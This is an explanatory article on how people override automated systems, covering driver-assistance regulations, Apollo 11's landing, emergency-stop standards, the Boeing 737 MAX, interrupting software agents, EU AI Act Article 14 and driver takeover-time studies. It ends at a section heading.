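# Human override of autonomous systems: safety, user intent and learning from interventions

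## What an override is and what it is for

An override is a human action that stops, replaces or alters the decision of an automated system, either while the system is running or before its decision takes effect. Examples include a driver braking while the car steers itself, a pilot taking control back from the autopilot, a warehouse manager cancelling an order that the stock software was about to send, and an office worker halting an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) before it emails the wrong client.

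Definitions of an override differ between fields. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision, defines it as any action the driver takes to intervene temporarily through the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering. Lingua Franca's *Override*, a page from a design guide for AI products, describes it as the ability to take partial or complete command of a system, or to hand command over to it. It helps to distinguish the action from the ability, because a car can offer the ability and still hit something when the driver doesn't use it.

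### Where a person can enter the loop

Most autonomous systems run the same loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a program picks an action, motors or brakes carry it out, and the result changes what the sensors measure next. Software agents also fit this description. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from a textbook definition by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. For an agent that shops or does research online, the environment may be a web browser and the action a click.

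A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as turning on the heat below 19 degrees. A self-driving car's policy is often a large neural network that learned its rule from examples. Nobody wrote that rule down, and people can't simply read it off the network, which is one reason to give them a way to override the system.

A person can intervene at any of the three steps. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a car that is parking itself and is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver could stand between the car and the tree, so that the sensors pick up an obstacle and the car turns back sooner. She could change the decision by telling the car to keep a greater distance for this one manoeuvre. She could take over just the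 action by pressing a button each time the car should change direction. She could also park the car herself. The sensible choice depends on what has gone wrong. If mud covers a camera, for example, the problem is in the sensing, and a new distance setting may not help.

When a person intervenes matters as much as where. The system can ask for permission before it acts, using an approval prompt. UNECE's rules describe one for lane changes, in which the car proposes the change with a visual signal and gives the driver enough time to answer. If the driver doesn't answer, the car stays in its lane. Even if the driver approves, the car must not change lanes if something blocks the target lane or the reason for moving no longer applies.

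While the system is acting, a person can pause it, correct it or take over the task entirely. In Herrmann's mildest case, a driver stops automatic parking while preschoolers walk past, then lets it continue. In more demanding interventions, the user temporarily changes a threshold or tests how the system responds to a different setting. Herrmann ranks six levels of intervention by how much planning each requires of the user. He based this on a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test the ranking experimentally.

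Once a system has acted, the user can only try to undo the action, which is a borderline case of an override. Undo works on a draft report or an order that has not left the warehouse, but not on a collision. Software agents therefore have options that cars lack. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts these agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant may have no such control, but can pause the agent, ask for changes to earlier work and have it run steps again. The essay's main claim is that developers choose among these arrangements, and that even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every action.

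An override is also temporary. Herrmann distinguishes intervention from the emergency stop, which shuts a system down and may require an awkward restart, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. For example, brake assistants in trucks sometimes brake when a car cuts in from a motorway entrance, so some drivers switch the assistant off there, and some of them forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would remove that risk. In ordinary usage the emergency stop is an override too, since a person's decision replaces the machine's, but it is a blunt one, and people tend to avoid it because restarting can be awkward.

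### Who has to be ready

The operator, the driver or pilot with the controls in reach, is the obvious person to override a machine. In cars, how ready that person must be depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver watches the road throughout, stays responsible and must, under UNECE's rules, be able to override at any time. From level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task within the conditions its maker has specified. Level 3 still requires a "fallback-ready user", SAE International's term for someone who may stop driving but must take over when the car signals. Levels 4 and 5 do not require one.

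The human's job changes substantially between level 2 and level 3. A level 2 driver has to notice problems unaided, whereas a level 3 user can expect a request to take over. The design has to allow for the possibility that no one responds to that request. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to the new UN rules on automated driving by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if its fallback user fails to respond.

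When a car has no driver, other people may still need to override it. Passengers may want to stop or redirect the car, and remote staff can advise it or help someone at the scene. Sometimes a person unfamiliar with the car needs to take control. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo driverless taxi that stopped sideways across a road during a U-turn near a shooting, with an ambulance stuck behind it. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo's staff and got into the front seat about 30 seconds later. With the staff talking to him, he took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The company trains emergency crews for such situations, and Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's operations staff can confirm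 that a car will not move and explain how to disengage the system, cut the power or drive the car by hand.

### Apollo 11 and the partial override

The police officer took over everything. Many overrides take over less, and the best-known one happened about two minutes before the first Moon landing.

Lingua Franca uses the Apollo 11 landing to make the sound point that an override need not switch the automation off, but it gets the details wrong. The guide says that "the commander Lt. Michael Collins" took manual control of the altitude subsystem. NASA's *Mission Director's Summary Report, Apollo 11* (1969) lists Neil Armstrong as commander and Lieutenant Colonel Collins as command module pilot, and Collins was in lunar orbit at the time. The NASA history that the guide appears to cite, *Apollo 11*, also names Armstrong. He took manual control of the spacecraft's attitude, meaning its tilt,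 rather than its altitude.

*Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, by the engineer Al Ragsdale, describes three programs that the lander's computer offered for the last phase of the landing. P65 was fully automatic and P67 fully manual. In P66, the pilot tilted the craft with a hand controller to steer it across the surface and set the rate of descent with a switch, one foot per second for each click, while the computer ran the engine throttle to hold that rate. During the approach, before any of these programs started, the pilot could also nudge the hand controller to move the landing target and leave all the flying to the computer.

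Computer alarms had kept the crew's attention inside the cabin, and by the time Armstrong could study the ground, the computer was taking them towards a large crater and a field of boulders, some two or three metres across. In *The First Lunar Landing*, an annotated transcript compiled by Jones (1995), Armstrong recalls that he first thought of landing short of the crater, for its scientific value, but then saw that he could not stop in time. Rather than move the landing target, he levelled the craft to keep its forward speed, flew past the boulders and landed on smoother ground. The descent took 36 seconds longer than planned, mostly because of the detour. He landed with enough fuel for about 45 more seconds, including some 20 seconds reserved for aborting.

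NASA also wrote in its mission report that an automatic descent would have ended in the boulder field. Ragsdale thinks a landing in P65 would probably have been a crash, because the computer's estimate of its position was off by about four miles. That judgement was made long afterwards about a landing nobody attempted, but nothing in the record makes it look unreasonable. NASA gave up on P67 before the flight, when simulations showed that flying everything by hand overloaded the pilot. Every Apollo landing used P66, and P65 and P67 were eventually removed from the computer to free memory.

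### Four roles

Armstrong overrode the system to keep two people alive. Protection is the first role of an override and the one most people think of, but an override can also be evidence of what a person wants, data for improving the system, and part of the argument that the system is safe enough to use.

To protect people, an override has to end in a safe state, a condition the system can hold without unreasonable risk. For a car, that usually means standing still out of traffic. UNECE's rules require a level 2 car to come to a safe stop if its driver stays unresponsive through a series of warnings. But what counts as safe depends on the surroundings. A lander a few hundred feet up has nowhere to stop, and the Waymo was standing still when it blocked the ambulance. UNECE also defines controllability, the probability that people can avoid harm once a hazardous condition has arisen. An override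 protects people only to the extent that this probability is high, which takes more than a brake pedal.

The second role concerns the user's intent, which designers often describe with a reward function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. A simple one for a car might add points for progress and subtract some for braking harshly and for passing close to cyclists. Designers can write the formula themselves or have a program infer it from what people do. If drivers keep slowing a car that passes a metre from cyclists, the penalty for closeness is probably too small. But people also override for reasons unrelated to danger or error. One of Herrmann's examples is a driver who slows the car to enjoy the scenery.

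Overrides can also help improve the system. Herrmann points out that a system that keeps running in the background during an intervention can record it, and that developers can use the recordings as examples to retrain the policy, preferably with a human expert approving the change. A single intervention rarely justifies retraining. If a car parks too close to a tree once, the driver can correct it and leave the setting alone, but if the tree is outside her house, the setting should change because the problem is likely to recur.

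The fourth and least familiar role of an override is as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The override can appear there as a safeguard ("if this fails, the driver will brake") or as a record of what happened when someone braked. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN's draft rules for automated driving used the safety-case approach instead of a single pass mark. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, then monitor them on the road and record safety-relevant data.

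Lingua Franca objects to treating an override as a failure of the system, a habit that cuts across all four roles. It says the car industry does this, and that California tracks these "disengagements" as a measure of how ready the technology is. The guide expects this view to hold back cars that are meant to share control with people. It argues that people bring context no machine has learned, such as past experience or a reading of other drivers' habits, and that people on the street still communicate through gestures and speech. An override may therefore mean that the system is working as intended, with a person supplying context the machine lacks.

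That is right about the scenery and largely right about Apollo 11, but the guide goes too far when it suggests that a system may be "functional 100% of the time" and still need a human to deal with the world around it. A car that cannot follow a police officer's hand signals lacks an ability that driving requires, even if all its parts work. The guide also has no data on how many overrides correct real faults. Still, counting every override as a failure may give test drivers a reason to wait a moment longer before they brake.

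### One press of the brake

A level 2 car is steering itself along a country road at a steady 80 km/h when it comes up behind a cyclist, with a van approaching from the other direction. The driver presses the brake, waits for the van to pass, steers round the cyclist and then lets the car take over the steering again. Under UNECE's definition, pressing the brake is a driver override, whatever the driver's reason.

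To judge whether an override protected anyone, an engineer needs to know what the car would have done without it. Pressing the brake prevented nothing if the car was going to slow down half a second later anyway, but it may have saved a life if the car had failed to detect the cyclist. The recording of the press looks much the same in both cases, so the engineer has to rerun the scene in simulation or find out what the software was planning.

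Someone trying to learn the driver's wishes has a different problem, because a single press can have several explanations. The driver may always want more room around cyclists, may have been worried about the van, or may have pressed for a reason unrelated to the cyclist, such as a child feeling sick in the back seat. Only more presses, or a question to the driver, can show which explanation is right.

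The seconds before the press are the most valuable to the team that trains the policy, because they show the car handling a situation in a way its driver would not accept. The press itself is a less reliable guide, because a driver who brakes late gives the team an example of late braking.

Someone writing a safety case may want to cite a driver's braking behind a cyclist as proof that drivers step in when they should. Supporting that claim requires knowing how many drivers approached a cyclist in the same way and did not brake. A log of brake presses cannot provide that number because it has no entries for drivers who never touched the pedal.

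## How control passes from the machine to a person

When the driver braked behind the cyclist, one movement of the foot set off a sequence of steps in the car. A sensor registered the pedal, software compared the driver's demand with its own, the automation gave up part of the driving, the driver drove, and a little later the automation resumed. An override can fail at any of these steps, and a fix for one failure often makes another more likely.

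### From the pedal to the brakes

A car can fail to respond to a deliberate input or respond to an accidental one. A driver may push against the steering wheel while the lane keeping pushes back, or may brush the wheel with a knee while reaching for a bottle. Designers distinguish the two with a threshold, usually a force that the input has to exceed for a certain time. A higher threshold filters out more accidental inputs, but it also makes a deliberate override take more effort.

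UNECE Regulation 171, which covers level 2 cars, limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons (paragraph 5.5.3.4), about the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram bag. It sets no such limit for braking. The driver's braking counts as an override if it would slow the car more sharply than the system's own braking, so a light press on the pedal has no effect when the system is already braking harder.

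That comparison is a simple case of control arbitration, the rule that determines whose command reaches the actuators (the motors, brakes or control surfaces that move the machine) when person and machine disagree. If the driver's command is for a deceleration of 3 m/s² and the car's is for 2, the brakes deliver 3. Taking the larger value works for braking, because braking too hard is usually safer than braking too little, but it makes no sense for steering.

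Some designs blend the two commands instead. The wheels turn by *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *m*, where *h* is the person's steering angle, *m* is the machine's, and *a* is the person's share of control. This feels smooth as long as the two roughly agree. But if a tree is straight ahead, and the person steers 10 degrees left while the machine steers 10 degrees right, equal shares give a steering angle of zero and the car drives into the tree.

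UNECE avoids this by giving the driver's input priority for as long as the override lasts. It also separates speed from steering, so the brake overrides only the features that control speed and the wheel overrides only those that steer. The driver behind the cyclist may therefore have controlled only the speed at first while the car still steered, much as Armstrong tilted the lander while the computer ran the throttle.

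Splitting the task like this makes mode confusion more likely, in which a person misunderstands what the automation is doing. A driver who thinks the brake switched everything off may be startled by a tug at the wheel. Worse, a driver who thinks the steering assistance is still on may let go of the wheel in a bend. UNECE requires the car to show whether its assistance is active or on standby, and drivers must be able to tell that display apart from the one for any more automated system in the same car. If the driver turns the assistance off, the car must not switch to another mode that keeps it moving or steering by itself.

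An abrupt handover is dangerous too. In a long bend, the lane-keeping system supplies part of the steering force, and if that force suddenly stops, the car runs wide before the driver has tightened their grip. When a fault occurs, the system must reduce its assistance gradually if it is safe to do so. If the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking, it must keep assisting as far as it can and warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration.

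UNECE's general requirement is that the driver can control the car whatever the system does, including when it fails or switches off, with time allowed for the driver to react. One method it lists is to limit the steering output. In ordinary lane keeping, a passenger car's sideways acceleration normally stays within 3 m/s² and may increase by no more than about 5 m/s² each second. On a straight road, a steering fault just inside both limits would still move the car about 0.8 metres sideways in the first second. That is roughly the gap between a car and the edge of its lane, and a driver may well need more than a second to react.

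The last step is the return to automation. After the driver overrides the system by braking, the system must not resume speed control until the driver takes a separate action, such as pressing a button. After an override with the accelerator, it must resume by itself. This makes sense because a driver who accelerates usually wants to go faster only briefly, whereas a driver who brakes may have seen a danger that is still there. The paragraph on steering has no such rule, so the car may start steering again as soon as the driver stops turning the wheel. After passing the cyclist, our driver could have steering assistance back on and speed control still off, and would have to read the display to be sure.

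The system has other safeguards against unwanted re-engagement. After the emergency brake stops the car, the system must not drive off without the driver's input. The system is also off at every new engine start, whatever the driver chose on the last trip.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a second series of amendments to Regulation 171, according to a secretariat note, GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the new rules let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it elsewhere. The car used to stay in its lane if the driver did nothing, but now it may overtake unless the driver overrides it.

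The group objects that eye-tracking can show where drivers look but not whether they are paying attention to the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) covers a January 2026 meeting where China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems, which doesn't show that the earlier versions were safe.

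### When the driver may look away

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system. The car drives itself at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver may be reading on the car's screen, so an accidental override could give control to someone who isn't watching the road.

The guards are therefore stronger than at level 2. The steering threshold has to vary with the driver's attention, so a turn of the wheel that overrides the system when the driver is watching the road may not be enough when the driver is looking down. The off switch must require an action that people seldom perform by accident, such as a double or long press, and the driver must have control of the steering when the system goes off. Braking with no hands on the wheel slows the car but leaves the system on. It also starts a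 transition demand, the system's request that the driver take over.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but paragraph 6.3.6 allows the car to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is a good rule when a driver wakes suddenly and steers towards a lorry in the next lane. But if the lorry is a sensor error and the driver is swerving around a real obstacle, the rule takes away the driver's protection against the car's mistake.

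In May 2026 the British government proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). "Deactivate" would be only slightly more accurate, because the car may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre.

Most handovers at this level should begin with a transition demand. The car gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, shuts off whatever the driver was doing on its screens, and keeps driving. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include vibration. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over control once it has confirmed that the driver is paying attention. The driver can also take control by turning the wheel firmly enough.

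If nobody responds, the car begins what the United Nations calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began, except after a severe failure. It slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on. Cars that use the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, which can keep them from stopping in a live motorway lane.

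Suppose a driver has fallen asleep at 130 km/h and the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds. It travels about 360 metres before it starts to brake and about another 160 while braking at 4 m/s², so it stops about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the first warning. If the car can foresee an event, such as the driver's motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. It can't demand a takeover for a load that has just fallen off a lorry until it detects the load, and it has to deal with the obstacle itself in the meantime.

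A level 2 driver isn't supposed to look away at all, so the time limits run from the moment the driver does. Under UNECE's original text, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds and escalate the warning within another three. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin its stopping procedure within ten seconds of that escalation. The longest permitted delay before the procedure begins is 18 seconds, or about 650 metres at motorway speed. Drivers who trigger the procedure more than once can't use the system again until the next engine start.

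### Emergency stops

Factories have dealt with the same problem for much longer, and their bluntest answer is the emergency stop, the red button on a yellow background. What the button does to the machine varies. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators immediately, and the machine coasts or relies on mechanical brakes.
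- Category 1 keeps the power on to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on, so that a motor can hold its position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the builder chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Category 2 is for ordinary stops because it leaves the power on, so the machine could move again if its controls are faulty.

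Some machines need power to stay safe while they stop, so the stop has to leave that power on until the danger is over. Without power, a heavy grinding wheel that relies on its motor for braking spins for much longer, a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load, and a two-legged robot can fall on anyone next to it. In a moving car, a power cut can take away the steering assistance just when the driver needs it. Cutting the power at once may be the safest choice for a saw with a good mechanical brake.

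ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, treats the button as a supplement to other safeguards, never as a replacement. A guard that keeps hands out of a press works even if nobody has noticed any danger, but an emergency stop works only after somebody has noticed the danger and pressed the button, and by then a hand may already be in the press. The standard also requires the button to work at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions. The stop command stays in force until someone resets the button by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. This last rule resembles UNECE's ban on resuming speed control after the driver has braked. If the button works by radio, a failure of the radio link can also prevent it from working.

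### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a working override, and two of these aircraft still crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave wrong readings.

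On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active. A thumb switch on the column moved the stabiliser electrically and took priority over MCAS, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot let go. Two cutout switches between the seats stopped MCAS for good by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

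On the MAX, either cutout switch disabled the pilot's electric thumb switch as well as the automatic commands. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches had cut only the automatic commands. A MAX crew that used the cutout switches then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which the force of the air can make very hard to turn at high speed.

The pilots also had difficulty recognising that they needed to use the cutout switches. Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. The checklist that called for the switches was for a stabiliser that moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts. The false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser's movement without the alerts that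 would accompany it in a real sensor failure.

On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX encountered the fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS with the thumb switch more than twenty times, but nobody used the cutout switches, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

After that crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews about the cutout procedure. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew followed part of it. They recognised that they needed the cutout switches, which the Lion Air crew apparently had not, and used them. But they could not move the hand wheel because the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off power. The flight data then show the electric control working again, which means the cutout was no longer in effect. MCAS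 pushed the nose down once more, and the crew could not recover.

The FAA cleared a redesigned version to fly in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't tilt the stabiliser too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column alone. Boeing also corrected the alert for sensor disagreement, the checklists changed, and pilots had to train in a simulator. European regulators also allowed crews to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Most of these changes follow the principle of ISO 13850 by making pilots need an override less often and less urgently, which was the right priority.

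### Stopping a software agent

A software agent has no momentum, unlike an aircraft or a press, but stopping it can leave its work in a bad state. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary programs, points out that an error that often remains text in a chat can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money in live software.

Users can interrupt an agent, pause it or undo what it has done. An interrupt that kills the program at once resembles a category 0 stop. A pause that lets the current step finish is closer to category 2, because the agent can resume where it left off. The choice between them matters a lot for a payroll run but hardly at all for a report in progress.

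Suppose an agent is paying 900 employees and the manager notices that it is using last month's hours. She stops it after 400 payments. That money has already left the account, and the agent's record may be one payment behind the bank's. If someone corrects the hours and restarts the run from the beginning, 400 people will be paid twice. But letting the agent finish would have paid the other 500 based on the wrong hours too. The manager needs a stop that takes effect between two payments and leaves an exact list of those already made.

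Programmers have good tools for limiting the harm from an interruption, but these have to be in place before anyone presses stop. A database can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so stopping halfway leaves the old data in place. A payment can carry a unique number so that the bank can refuse a second payment with the same number. An email program can hold a message for thirty seconds before sending it, and a recycle bin lets the user reverse a deletion.

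The kind of action also affects how easily a user can step in. As Chen and colleagues note, an agent that works through mouse clicks takes many small steps, while a single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can do the work of many clicks. The command is often easier to check in a log afterwards, but it gives the user fewer chances to intervene. If it deletes the wrong folder, the folder may be gone before the user has read the command. A single click can also do harm if it confirms a deletion or a payment.

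Some actions cannot really be undone. The user can apologise for an email or ask for a payment back, but both are new actions that may fail, and nobody can make a leaked password secret again. In these cases the override has to come before the action, as an approval prompt or a limit on what the agent can do. The controls that Chen and colleagues discuss include narrower permissions and referral to a person, which apply before an action, and rollback, which applies afterwards. They surveyed existing work and did not test how often users stop an agent in time.

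A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. Closing the chat window may leave a job running on a rented server, or a second agent still working through instructions from the first. If the interface then shows "stopped", it causes the same kind of mode confusion as a misleading dashboard light.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some AI systems to have an override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These systems include software for screening job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products.

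According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the person in charge must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A recruiter can disregard a bad ranking of applicants without hurrying. Stopping in a safe state is harder, and a system that halted in the middle of the payroll run would arguably not meet that requirement.

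Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which usually excludes an office agent that sorts files or books travel. It mostly does not cover cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval, under rules such as Regulations 171 and 157. It also requires only that a person be able to intervene, and the 737 MAX would have met a requirement for a cutout switch.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed that date without changing the article's wording. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*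 (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. They are supposed to give developers a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Developers still have to work out for themselves what counts as a safe state for their own systems.

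## Whether people notice and act in time

A stop button like the one in Article 14 is useful only if someone presses it early enough, and research shows that drivers and users of AI agents often intervene late or not at all.

### The time budget

An override prevents harm only if it takes effect before the harm does. The person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, and then the machine has to respond. Written as a condition:

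time to notice + time to decide + time to act + machine's response time < time to harm

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the driver takes three seconds to start braking after it comes into view. The car travels about 108 metres in that time. Braking hard, at 6 m/s², takes about 109 metres more, so the lorry has to come into view at least 217 metres away for the driver to stop in time.

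A driver needs *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds of warning, where *t* is the delay before braking, *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. Here each term is three seconds. Doubling the speed would raise the second term to six seconds without changing the first.

Starting slightly late costs a lot, because a car sheds much of its speed near the end of a stop. It is still doing half its original speed when it has used up three quarters of its stopping distance. If the lorry comes into view at 217 metres, the car reaches it at these speeds:

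| Delay before braking | Speed at the lorry |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 km/h |
| 3.5 s | 53 km/h |
| 4 s | 75 km/h |
| 5 s | 106 km/h |
| 6 s | 130 km/h |

The driver could also steer around the lorry, which often takes less distance than stopping. But that works only if the next lane is free, and checking it takes time too.

An approval prompt removes the deadline because the agent waits for an answer, but the user can still fail to notice that the command on the screen is dangerous.

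### How long drivers take

Researchers call the driver's share of this time budget the takeover time. It runs from the car's request, or from the moment the hazard appears, to the driver's first deliberate input. Many experiments count an input as deliberate if it turns the wheel more than two degrees or moves the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average of 520 mean takeover times, each from a different test condition, was 2.72 seconds. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

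Holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to drivers' response time. Drivers who got a sound or a vibration responded about 1.4 seconds faster than those who got only a visual warning, although few studies made that comparison. Drivers also responded more slowly when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues put this down to motivation, since someone with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. Age had no consistent effect.

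The figure of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for ordinary driving. Participants responded one second faster the second time they had to take over, and most of the experiments tested the same people more than once. The means also exclude participants who never reacted.

The mean is also the wrong measure of safety, because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own results, giving the example of a driver who has fallen asleep. They also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver tend to produce some very slow drivers.

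*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. In one simulator experiment it lists, young drivers in moderately dense traffic took an average of 3.32 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. Suppose such drivers get seven seconds' warning, a common choice in experiments, at 130 km/h. The brakes need three of those seconds, which leaves four for the driver, so the average driver stops with a little room to spare. But most takeover times are fairly short, while some are much longer. If they follow a log-normal curve, a standard shape for such data, about one driver in four would start braking too late to stop. Some of those drivers would steer clear instead, but a manufacturer that looked only at the average would miss the risk to the slower drivers.

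The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds of warning. From most of these studies, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time (the wait for the driver's first input) of 2.65 seconds, and an average of 6 further seconds for the driver to respond sensibly. The 6-second figure partly reflects which warnings researchers chose to test, because in eight of the eleven studies in the table, the recommended warning was the longest one tested or longer still.

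Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. They also warn against asking much too early, because drivers may think the request is a false alarm. The idea is reasonable, but the prediction would have to work for the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to predict. The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 looks sensible by comparison, provided the car detects the hazard in time.

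Some cars on sale give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars reached the limits of their steering assistance. One issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the fastest mean time in the 2019 meta-analysis was longer than either warning, so a driver of either car has to catch the problem by watching the road instead of waiting for the alert.

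*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* pools 51 studies and links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of those crashes, but emergencies also produce both fast reactions and crashes. The 2019 meta-analysis associates urgency with faster takeovers, while this one associates urgent requests with slower takeovers.

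People also make cruder decisions under time pressure. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, ran two simulator studies with 54 drivers each. The car suggested an action, such as overtaking or avoiding a collision, and told the driver how accurate its suggestions were. The researchers compared each choice with the best one, judged by how people had rated the possible gains and losses. Drivers came close to the best choice when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, but with less time they tended to take the simple, cautious option whatever the car suggested. That is often a good habit on a motorway, but it means that a hurried override is weak evidence that the car's plan was bad.

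### The seconds after the driver takes over

Simulators let researchers control the hazard, but participants know that nobody can get hurt. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used recordings from real roads instead. Their dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, all with driver assistance that requires supervision. After excluding turns, lane changes, stops at red lights and some other cases, they analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

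The researchers measured danger by the time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

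This delay occurs because a driver who has just touched the pedal isn't yet braking hard enough to stop the time to collision from falling. In the example above, it keeps falling until the car decelerates at more than 3.3 m/s² relative to the one ahead (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap). Most drivers did recover, and Wang and Zhou estimate that about three quarters of these conflicts had eased within five seconds. But a car that withdraws all its help as soon as the driver touches the pedal may do so at the most dangerous moment. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking builds up, which seems right.

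The recordings also show people catching things that the car may have missed. In about 30% of the 323 cases of rapid closing that the researchers reviewed on video, a vehicle in plain view was missing from the car's logged data, or appeared there late or in the wrong place. The driver took over in each of these cases, but the data cannot show which component was at fault.

The collection cannot show how often drivers take over when they should, because it leaves out those who didn't.

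### Why attention fades

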